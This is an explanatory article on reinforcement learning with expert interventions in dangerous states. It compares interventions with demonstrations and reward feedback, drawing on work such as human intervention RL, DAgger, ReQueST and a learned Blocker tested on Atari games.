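# Reinforcement learning with an expert in the loop for high-risk states

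## Why a learner needs an expert standing by in dangerous states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. It suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as video games, which a program can lose a million times while learning to play well. On a road, in a hospital or beside an assembly robot, a single bad trial can injure someone, and later improvement does not undo the injury. One answer is to let the system practise while an expert watches and can override it. The expert may be a person or another program that the designers already trust to act safely.

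*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the arrangement to a driving lesson. A student drives while an instructor sits alongside and takes over when an accident looks likely. The student learns from both their own attempts and the instructor's takeovers. In reinforcement learning, the student corresponds to the learner, the instructor to the expert, and each takeover to an intervention.

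### What the learner does at each step

At each step the learner observes a state: for a car, its position and speed, the road ahead and the surrounding traffic. It picks an action, such as braking or steering left, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so the learner tries to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

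$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the present value of later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Penalties shrink by the same rule. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and $\gamma$ is 0.95, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its full penalty, so the learner has very little reason to start avoiding it.

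The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, turns this equation into an update. After every step it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. News of a crash therefore enters the estimates at the step where the crash happens, and spreads back to earlier steps only through further updates.

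A learner has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimated reward, it might never discover a better one. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with probability ε. A table in *Reinforcement Learning* compares two actions and shows that ε-greedy gives the worse-looking one a 5 per cent chance whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Another rule in the table weights actions by their estimated rewards, which cuts that chance to almost zero when the gap is wide. This helps only if the estimates are roughly right, and the estimates for actions the learner has never tried are guesses.

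Many learners store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw training examples from it. The policy that produced the stored actions is called the behaviour policy, and it can differ from the policy the learner is trying to improve. On-policy methods need actions chosen by the current policy, while off-policy methods can learn from actions chosen by anyone, including a human, so they are well suited to settings where an expert sometimes takes control.

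### Why trial and error cannot avoid the first catastrophe

A high-risk state is a situation in which some available action may cause serious or irreversible harm. A catastrophe is an outcome that must not happen even once, including during training. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) leaves it to the human overseer to decide which actions are catastrophic, and separates these from actions that are merely poor. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

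A model-free learner learns values or a policy directly, without building a model of how the environment responds. If it has no prior knowledge, it will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and suffered the result. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about states, arguing that random exploration must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. In a task such as helicopter hovering, they warn, ε-greedy exploration may crash the aircraft constantly. Raising the penalty for a crash cannot prevent the first one, because the learner receives the penalty only afterwards.

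The words "or a similar one" leave room for learning from milder accidents. A neural network generalises, so a scrape against a kerb might teach a learner something about walls. But designers cannot arrange for a mild accident to precede every severe one, and they cannot be sure the network will treat the two as alike. Saunders and colleagues also allow that a model-based learner, which builds a model of its environment, might foresee some harms from what it has learned in safe regions, just as chemists avoid some substances to which no human has ever been exposed. The claim is therefore only that a learner needs some other source of knowledge to avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced, and a learner that starts from nothing has no such source. Theorists have since made this limit precise.

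Designers can supply that knowledge in other ways. They can train the learner in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. But Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Designers can also have the learner imitate a careful human before it starts exploring. This makes the start much safer, but small departures from the human's behaviour can still be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can reintroduce hazardous behaviour. An expert standing by can handle the dangers that remain after this preparation, provided they act in time.

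### Harms that a late correction can prevent, and harms that it cannot

How early an expert must intervene depends on the harm. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it would prevent it. In the video game Pong, they declared the bottom of the screen off limits, and a paddle drifting towards it can always move up at the last moment. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier and no final movement will reach the ball. Driving involves both kinds of harm. A car creeping towards a pedestrian can stop, but one that has entered an icy bend too fast may have no good action left.

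*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the second case for medicine. It defines a dead-end as a state from which the bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next, though that outcome may be many steps away. To find such states, the paper sets the reward to −1 for reaching the bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The negative of the optimal action value, $-Q^*(s,a)$, is then the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If that probability is 1 for every action, the state is a dead-end.

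They applied the method to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and estimated that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Because the estimates come from past records, nobody could test what another treatment would have done. The figures are therefore better evidence that dead-ends can form early than that any particular doctor made a mistake.

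An expert can't help once the learner has reached a dead-end, so the expert needs to stand by in the states just before it, where some actions lead in and others still lead away. How much the expert must know depends on how early the harm becomes unavoidable. If a catastrophe is locally avoidable, the overseer needs to recognise imminent danger and supply one action that averts it. Saunders and colleagues point out that their overseers needed no skill at the games. If harm becomes unavoidable long before it happens, the expert must intervene while the scene still looks ordinary, which takes a much deeper understanding of the environment. Their experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so their success is little evidence that oversight would work for the harder kind.

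### The loop

With an expert present, each step of training runs as follows.

1. The learner observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The gate decides whether the learner or the expert acts. The gate may be a person or an automatic rule, and some papers call it a switch.
3. The system carries out the learner's action or puts the expert's in its place. If the expert replaces a single action, this is blocking. If the expert keeps control for several steps and then hands it back, it is a takeover.
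4. The environment returns a reward and the next state, and the system stores the transition with a mark showing who was in control.
5. The learner updates its policy and its value estimates from the stored data.

A learner can keep acting while it updates its policy. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one process operates the robot while another trains on the stored data and periodically sends over a new policy.

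*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the example of a robot washing a cup. An operator who takes over might be preventing a drop, repositioning the cup or finishing the wash, and the learner should draw a different lesson from each. The survey recommends recording the autonomous, intervention and resumed stretches separately, along with the trigger for the takeover, the action proposed and the action executed. It counts a task completed after an intervention as assisted, even if the robot did the last part alone. It also warns that a fall in the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the expert is in control, is not an improvement if failures increase.

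The policy that actually runs in the environment is a mixture of the learner's policy $\pi_L$ and the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\pi_b = g\,\pi_E + (1-g)\,\pi_L.$$

Here $g$ is the gate's decision, 1 when the expert acts and 0 when the learner does, so one of them has full control at each step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses this form for a method in which a human driver takes control whenever the car enters a state the driver judges unsafe. The method is imitation learning, with no reward, but the control scheme is the same. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same mixture for a reinforcement learner whose expert is an automatic controller. In *HG-DAgger*, the human has access to the full state, while the learner receives only an observation of it. This difference is easy to miss in the formula, and it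 means that an expert's correction may rest on something the learner cannot detect.

In some designs the gate depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Peng and colleagues, whose main experiments use a trained policy as the expert, accept an action only if the expert would choose it with sufficient probability. The gate rejects the learner's proposal with probability $F(s)$. The probability of executing an action is then the expert's probability for it multiplied by $F(s)$, plus the learner's own probability for it if the gate accepts that action. Suppose that at a red light the learner brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3, that the gate rejects accelerating, and that the expert always brakes. Then $F$ is 0.3, and the car brakes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, although the learner alone would run three red lights in ten.

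### A design pattern and its names

Software engineers would call this arrangement a design pattern, meaning a reusable solution, with known drawbacks, to a recurring problem. In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Andersen and Maalej (2023) compiled ten patterns for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. They described most of them by the problem, the structure of the solution, the context it needs and the challenges it brings. The loop above can be described in the same way. The problem it addresses is the first catastrophe. It needs an expert who is reliable in the states that matter and, if the expert is human, an environment slow enough for a person to react. Its most obvious drawback is the attention it requires. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a study of autonomous driving, notes that continuous oversight places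 heavy demands on operators. The red-light example suggests another drawback, which is that a learner trained safely is not necessarily safe without the expert.

The pattern has no settled name. Before 2017, García and Fernández used a safe baseline policy that took over when the learner strayed into unfamiliar states. In 2017, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues described "protocol programs" in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. These place a human between learner and environment and treat the learner as a black box, so the same oversight works with any learning algorithm. The same year, an overlapping team, Saunders and colleagues, introduced "human intervention RL" and tried it on Atari games. Peng and colleagues coined "expert-in-the-loop RL" in 2021 for a version in which the expert keeps driving through the danger. "Human-in-the-loop RL" is now the most common label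 and also the loosest. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* applies it to human involvement at every stage from development to deployment, including the human feedback used to train ChatGPT.

Robotics researchers have since adopted this pattern under several names. In a system by Luo and colleagues, published in *Science Robotics* according to Tech Briefs, a person takes over a robot arm with a hand-held controller, and most tasks reach near-perfect success within one to two and a half hours of training. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) uses the term "installer in the loop", and *Q-OIL* (2026) describes learning from human interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) notes that most such methods still rely on the operator to decide when to step in. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned system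 decides when to intervene, makes the correction and returns control, with human takeover kept as a safety backstop.

The purpose of expert intervention has shifted along with the vocabulary. *UniIntervene* describes human guidance as a way to reduce "unsafe or unproductive exploration", and much of the recent robot work focuses on the unproductive kind. Luo and colleagues leave safety during training largely to the robot's low-level controller and value human corrections because they help with tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. In *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to intervene when the robot stalled. These results are good evidence that an expert can speed up learning, but interventions on a stalled robot don't test whether the expert would also step in before a catastrophe.

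## How this differs from demonstrations and from human feedback on reward

The three main ways a person can teach a learner are interventions, demonstrations and feedback on reward. A demonstration is a recording of the expert doing the task, made without the learner acting. In reward feedback, a person scores or compares behaviour, and these judgements either serve as the reward or train a model that predicts it. The three methods differ most in when the person acts, which largely determines what happens the first time the learner encounters a danger.

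| | Demonstrations | Reward feedback | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the human act? | Before the learner acts | Usually after the learner has acted | While the learner is acting |
| Which states do the data cover? | States the expert visits | States the learner visits, including accidents | States the learner reaches, and the expert's way out of them |
| What does the human convey? | Which action to take | How good some behaviour was, or which of two was better | That the learner should not continue, and usually what to do instead |
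| Who controls the executed action? | The expert while recording, the learner afterwards | The learner | The learner or the expert, as the gate decides |
| Can the human prevent a first catastrophe? | Only if the learner stays near what the expert showed | Usually not, unless people judge imagined behaviour beforehand | Yes, if the expert recognises the danger in time and can still avert it |

For example, a robot might have to walk 100 steps along a path two metres wide, with a wall on the left and a sheer drop on the right. Everyone who demonstrated the walk stayed within 30 centimetres of the middle, so the recordings contain no examples from the 70 centimetres nearest the drop.

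### Copying recorded behaviour

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It treats each recorded state as a question and the expert's action as the answer, and adjusts the policy until the expert's actions become as probable as possible. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_L(a|s)\big].$$

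There is no reward and no exploration, and the learner takes no action while people record. For dangerous tasks this is a real attraction.

When the learner acts for itself, a small steering error can put the robot 35 centimetres from the middle, just outside the range of the recordings. The policy still produces an action there, but no recorded example shows which action is right. The next error may be larger and carry the robot further out, where the recordings offer even less guidance. Researchers call this compounding error. *Physical AI* concludes that a policy can imitate recorded actions accurately and still fail when it runs.

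Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Suppose the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$, measured on the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi_L) \le J(\pi_E) + \epsilon T^2.$$

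The square appears because the clone can make an error at any of $T$ steps, and each error can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 100, the maximum total cost for 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing useful about a clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

The bound is an upper limit, and a typical run may do better. Suppose the robot takes 100 steps per run, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of making an error from which it never recovers. Then 63 per cent of runs contain such an error, and the average run spends about 37 steps off course. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average would be one step.

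### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the system trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner runs its policy, and the system records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels those states with the actions they would have taken.
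4. The system adds the labels to the dataset, retrains on all of it and returns to step 2.

A robot that has drifted 35 centimetres to the right now gets the label "steer left", so later policies know what to do there. The guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi_L) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,\epsilon T + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every step after it. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small. Taking $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 plus the constant, against 100 for cloning.

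That comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because $\epsilon$ is defined differently for each method. For cloning, it is the error on the expert's states, while for DAgger it is the lowest error a single policy could achieve across all the states visited during training. A low error is harder to achieve on such a varied set. DAgger's guarantee also assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$.

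For high-risk states, the factor $u$ matters more than either of these. If the robot steps off the edge early in the walk, no expert can bring it back, and nearly all the remaining steps are lost. Then $u$ is close to 100 and the bound returns to about 100. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, in which case the advantage over cloning disappears. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weaker when mistakes are harder to recover from.

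DAgger does not protect the learner while it gathers data, because the expert supplies labels while the system carries out the learner's actions. Ross and colleagues also allow a version in which the expert controls a fraction of the steps, but the algorithm picks those steps at random, regardless of danger. They report that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions*, call the human's lack of direct control a drawback because the human cannot guarantee safety when the learner enters unfamiliar states.

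In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), researchers used DAgger to teach a real drone, flown on a light tether, to avoid trees. They sorted its failures by cause and found that most crashes came from the camera's narrow field of view and from obstacles that were hard to see, such as branches and leaves. The human pilot could not pick these out from the background either, so the labels were of little help. Such crashes are tolerable for a tethered drone, but on the path, the learner would already have fallen by the time the expert labelled the recording.

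### How large is the gap between cloning and DAgger?

The contrast between $\epsilon T^2$ and $\epsilon T$ does not always hold. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain cloning can also achieve a loss of performance that grows only linearly with the length of the task. Their result uses the logarithmic loss given above and requires an expert who always chooses the same action in the same state, a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, and a family of policies that includes the expert's. Under those conditions, interactive labelling cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones' loss of performance, scaled for task length, did not worsen as tasks grew longer. They suspect that the practical benefits of interaction come from effects that existing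 theory describes too coarsely.

The results for cloning are worse, however, when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the expert's recordings alone. The corrections that steady either system would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the expert closely must risk destabilising one of them. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy without elaborate randomness.

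The two results are compatible. Simchowitz and colleagues explain that the more favourable guarantees require the learner to match the expert very strictly, which is feasible when choosing among buttons but not when setting an exact steering angle. They also find ways around their own result. Policies that commit to several actions at once did better in their simulations, and plain cloning works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out. On the path, though, spreading out the recordings means asking someone to walk near the edge.

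### Scoring behaviour and comparing it

Reward feedback does not require anyone to perform the task. In TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, a person watches the learner and gives it positive or negative scores as it acts. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to learners that see the screen of a video game. A neural network $\hat{H}(s,a)$ learns to predict the score $h$ that the human would give, and the learner picks the action with the highest prediction. Training minimises

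$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2,$$

where the weight $w$ reflects how likely it is that the person meant the score for that action. People take a moment to react, so Warnell and colleagues apply each score only to actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. By construction, a score cannot apply to an action that the learner has yet to take.

On the path, a robot moving at half a metre per second covers between 10 centimetres and two metres in that interval. An attentive person can give it bad scores as it drifts, which may turn it round before it reaches the edge. But the learner still chooses every step, so the person has to rely on it learning from the scores quickly enough. Saunders and colleagues tested a penalty without blocking, which also leaves control with the learner.

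Another approach asks people to compare two pieces of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward model $\hat{r}$ so that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

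where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If a clip of the robot keeping to the middle totals 1 and a clip of it drifting right totals −1, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.88. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ until such predictions fit the human answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method then maximises the predicted reward.

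With human feedback on reward, the judgement comes later still. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual cycle, in which a policy that starts out random collects behaviour and people compare segments of it afterwards. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1 per cent of the learner's interactions with its environment. This saves human effort, but it also means that there may be nobody watching when the robot nears the edge. The reward model can learn from a clip of a fall that falling is bad, but only after the robot has fallen.

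### Judging behaviour before anything happens

People can, however, also give reward feedback on behaviour that a learner has not yet carried out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this, called ReQueST. It trains a model to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses that model to generate imaginary sequences of behaviour, which a person labels as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model is learned from these labels. Some sequences are chosen because their predicted reward is uncertain, others because it is very high or very low, and others because they are unlike anything seen before. Those with very low predicted reward are useful for safety because they show the person what the reward model treats as dangerous.

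In a navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to detect every unsafe state, and the resulting system never entered the trap. Systems trained with feedback only on behaviour carried out in the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time when deployed. But the labels came from a simulated user that had access to the correct answers, and the data for the predictive model came from random actions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration can itself visit unsafe states, and suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead.

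Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried that with real people in a simulated arena much like the path beside the drop. The task was to collect apples without falling off an unfenced edge. Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the predictive model was trained on their recordings. Then, at each of two stages, one contractor rated short clips generated by that model, drawing curves that scored each moment, with negative values near the edge. The rating took ten hours in total. The finished system planned its movements using the predictive model and a reward model trained on the ratings.

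Even in its best case, a conventional reinforcement learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The penalty for a fall was 1, the same size as the reward for an apple, and larger penalties of 5 and 10 stopped it from learning the task. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by the contractors. Removing the recordings of those falls made little difference to the safety of the finished system, which suggests that it could learn to avoid the edge without any examples of falls. However, the ReQueST system collected two apples on average, while the conventional learner collected all three.

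Reward feedback can prevent a first catastrophe, but only under two conditions that ordinary scoring does not require: someone must explore the environment safely and thoroughly enough to train a predictive model, and people must be able to recognise danger in the imagined clips. Rahtz and colleagues add that the approach depends to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe, such as the ground beside an edge. There are no such states when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. Nobody overrides the system once it is running, so if the predictive model is wrong about a loose stone near the edge, no human will stop the agent from following a bad plan and falling.

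### Standing beside the robot

An expert in the loop can stop the robot's next step, or take control and walk it back to the middle. The data then contain states well to the right of the demonstrations, the actions that led there and a safe way back. DAgger could collect labels for many of the same states, but here the system carries out the expert's action instead of the learner's. The expert only needs to recognise when the robot is about to go too far, not predict the whole path.

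This protection depends on timing. A robot 70 centimetres from the middle, heading straight for the edge at half a metre per second, will reach it in 0.6 seconds, which leaves little margin for a human reaction. The expert would have to step in earlier or slow the robot down. If the expert always steps in at 70 centimetres, the last 30 centimetres are still missing from the data, so the robot learns where people stop it but may not learn that there is a drop.

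### When the channels overlap

Many systems combine interventions with demonstrations or feedback on reward, and interventions are not always used for reinforcement learning. HG-DAgger, for example, uses the human driver's takeovers as new examples for imitation. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points to a practical reason for such designs. When control switches constantly between policy and expert, the system oscillates and the expert struggles to give useful corrections.

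Goecks and colleagues tested demonstrations combined with interventions in pure imitation learning. Four people trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. After ten demonstrations and ten episodes with interventions, it landed successfully in 90 per cent of test runs, compared with 76 per cent after twenty demonstrations. The combination also used 38 per cent fewer human-supplied samples. Interventions alone did worst, because the drone started from a random policy and people had to correct it towards a behaviour it had never seen. With only four participants, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the explanation is plausible and matters beyond drones, because an expert who is busy teaching basic behaviour has less attention left for dangerous situations.

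Reinforcement learning can begin from demonstrations for the same reason. In the robot system by Luo and colleagues, people record 20 to 30 demonstrations before reinforcement learning with interventions begins. According to *Physical AI*, the system stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and each training batch draws equally on the two collections. A correction is therefore both an example of good behaviour and evidence of what an action leads to. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) use a single demonstration, with no human in the loop afterwards. Demonstrations can also precede reward feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method by Ibarz and colleagues that trains the learner on demonstrations and then has people compare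 behaviour. The method assumes that the demonstrations are always better than the learner's attempts.

An intervention can also serve as feedback, since a person who takes control is judging what came just before. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a method that penalises the states immediately before an intervention and rewards states in which nobody intervened. An expert who tolerates several errors before stepping in will make the early ones look acceptable, so the absence of an intervention is weak evidence that an action was good. *UniIntervene++* describes a milder use in a system called Sirius, which treats a takeover as both a corrective example and a sign of how much the human trusts the robot, and weights the stored data accordingly. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as preferences that directly guide the policy's updates, not as demonstrations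 to copy.

### When another channel is cheaper

Demonstrations are often the best choice when someone can already do the task well and the learner can recover from its mistakes. People can record them without supervising a learner, and cloning reaches stable behaviour quickly. If the path had a kerb and a lawn beside it, a few good recordings followed by a round or two of DAgger would probably be enough, and paying an expert to guard every step would be hard to justify. However, demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, and the learner can rarely do better than the people it copies.

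Feedback on reward can teach a task that people can't easily demonstrate, and the learner can outperform its trainers. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human judgements, although nobody could easily have demonstrated the movement. Their standard robotics tasks used 700 comparisons, which took 35 to 58 minutes at a typical three to five seconds each. Warnell and colleagues trained a learner at Atari bowling with only 15 minutes of scoring, and it often outscored its trainers. In both cases, failures happened in simulation and did no harm. Where a good simulator exists, scoring or comparison probably takes less human effort to teach good performance.

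Interventions demand more continuous attention than demonstrations or feedback on reward. Liu et al. describe a "human bottleneck", in which fatigue, slow reactions and labour costs limit how many robots people can supervise and for how long. Such supervision is justified only when a mistake would be worse than the burden of watching for it. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, a fall only ended an episode, so a developer who cared only about collecting apples could have accepted all 900 falls and saved 170 hours of human work. If the falls were real, the developer would need either that work beforehand or someone beside the robot who could stop it.

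## Blocking single dangerous actions

Blocking is the smallest form of intervention. The expert replaces a single dangerous action, such as a robot's step towards a drop, then immediately lets the learner choose again, so the learner works out the rest of the task itself.

### Pruning actions

Abel and colleagues called their version action pruning, because it removes dangerous actions from the learner's options as they come up. Their example is a grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into lava gives −200. When the learner tries to move into the lava, the human withholds the action from the environment. The learner gets no data showing that a human intervened. It observes that it is still on the same square and receives a reward of −200 or lower, which makes it less likely to try the move again.

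In a small world, the system can store each blocked combination of state and action in a table. Once the table contains every catastrophic combination, the human can stop watching.

The human's knowledge can be imperfect. Suppose their estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ of each action's value is within $\beta$ of the true value $Q^*(s,a)$. The system then allows only the actions

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{allowed}}(s) = \big\{a : Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta\big\}.$$

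The rule never removes the best action, because at worst the human underrates it by $\beta$ and overrates another action by $\beta$. By the same reasoning, any action the rule keeps is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. A move into the lava is about 200 points worse than the best move, so the rule always removes it if the human's errors stay below about 50 points.

Abel and colleagues state that the learner's whole policy can fall short by at most $4\beta$, but their proof covers only one action at a time. A learner that fell short by $4\beta$ at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is 100 times as much when $\gamma$ is 0.99. For preventing a catastrophe, though, the limit on single actions matters more.

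One test of pruning, or blocking dangerous actions, used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and treated it as a catastrophe for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. A program took the human's place and checked each action against the limit. After 400,000 actions, the unpruned learner performed almost as well as the pruned one, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. The test shows that blocking need not disrupt learning. It provides little evidence about human oversight, because a program could easily check for the danger without a human. Humans are useful for dangers that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. A table of past decisions is also not enough when the learner sees the game as screen images, because the same image may never appear twice.

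### From human decisions to a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues extended the idea to such games. In their scheme, human intervention RL, each step of the first phase runs as follows.

1. The human sees the current state and the action the learner proposes.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the environment instead.
3. The learner receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
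4. The system stores the state, the proposed action and a label recording whether the human blocked it.

A classifier called the Blocker then learns from the labelled decisions to predict which actions the human would stop. Once it performs well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaces the human.

The Blocker also needs a safe action to substitute. In Pong it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders it cancelled the shot but kept the movement. In Road Runner the learner received a penalty and had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its choice. The Blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so that at least one action was available. If every action in a state was dangerous, it would still let one through.

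### Why the Blocker errs towards false alarms

The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. A high threshold lets some catastrophes through, while a low one blocks many harmless actions, which slows learning but doesn't injure anyone.

The choice of threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose the score is an accurate probability $p$ that the action is catastrophic, that a missed catastrophe costs $C$ and that a needless block costs $c$. Blocking is then the better choice when

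$$pC > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{C+c}.$$

If a catastrophe is a thousand times worse than a needless block, the threshold should be about 0.001. If a catastrophe must never happen, no finite $C$ is high enough, and the threshold approaches zero. At zero, the Blocker would stop everything and the learner would learn nothing. Saunders and colleagues solve this by starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the learner can master the task.

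A low threshold lets the Blocker catch dangerous situations that it scores as slightly risky, but no usable threshold will catch those it scores as completely safe.

### Three Atari games

Saunders and Sastry oversaw the learners themselves, watching every frame for 4.5 hours while the games ran slowly. The Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers counted three events as catastrophes, which were entering the off-limits zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, learners caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

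With human intervention RL, learners caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong Blocker also worked for learners it had not been used with before, including one that used a different algorithm and another that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Collecting the labels was harder than the short oversight period suggests. In Space Invaders, a learner blocked from shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it, so for many episodes the human saw no attempts to shoot the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. A learner that quickly learns to avoid blocked actions is easier to protect, but it gives the Blocker fewer dangerous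 examples to learn from, and the human must watch for longer to collect them.

### Penalties without blocking

The learner receives a penalty for every blocked action, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalty alone would eventually be enough to prevent catastrophes. They trained other learners with a human blocking every catastrophe at first, then removed the blocking and kept the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain in an episode. In Space Invaders, the learning method capped every reward and penalty at 1 point, which made such a large penalty impossible. The learners trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes than learners with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

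The learner's attempted catastrophes had two likely causes. It chose its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance, or it might be forgetting what it had learned. To separate these causes, the researchers took a learner that had been training under the Blocker in Pong and switched off the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per episode.

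| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Learner always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate rose when the randomness was removed but learning continued. Switching off learning reduced the rate with or without the randomness. This is strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it trains on new data. (Here "catastrophic" describes the loss of memory, not an accident.) Once the learner avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties for going there, and further training can overwrite what it learned from them. After the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

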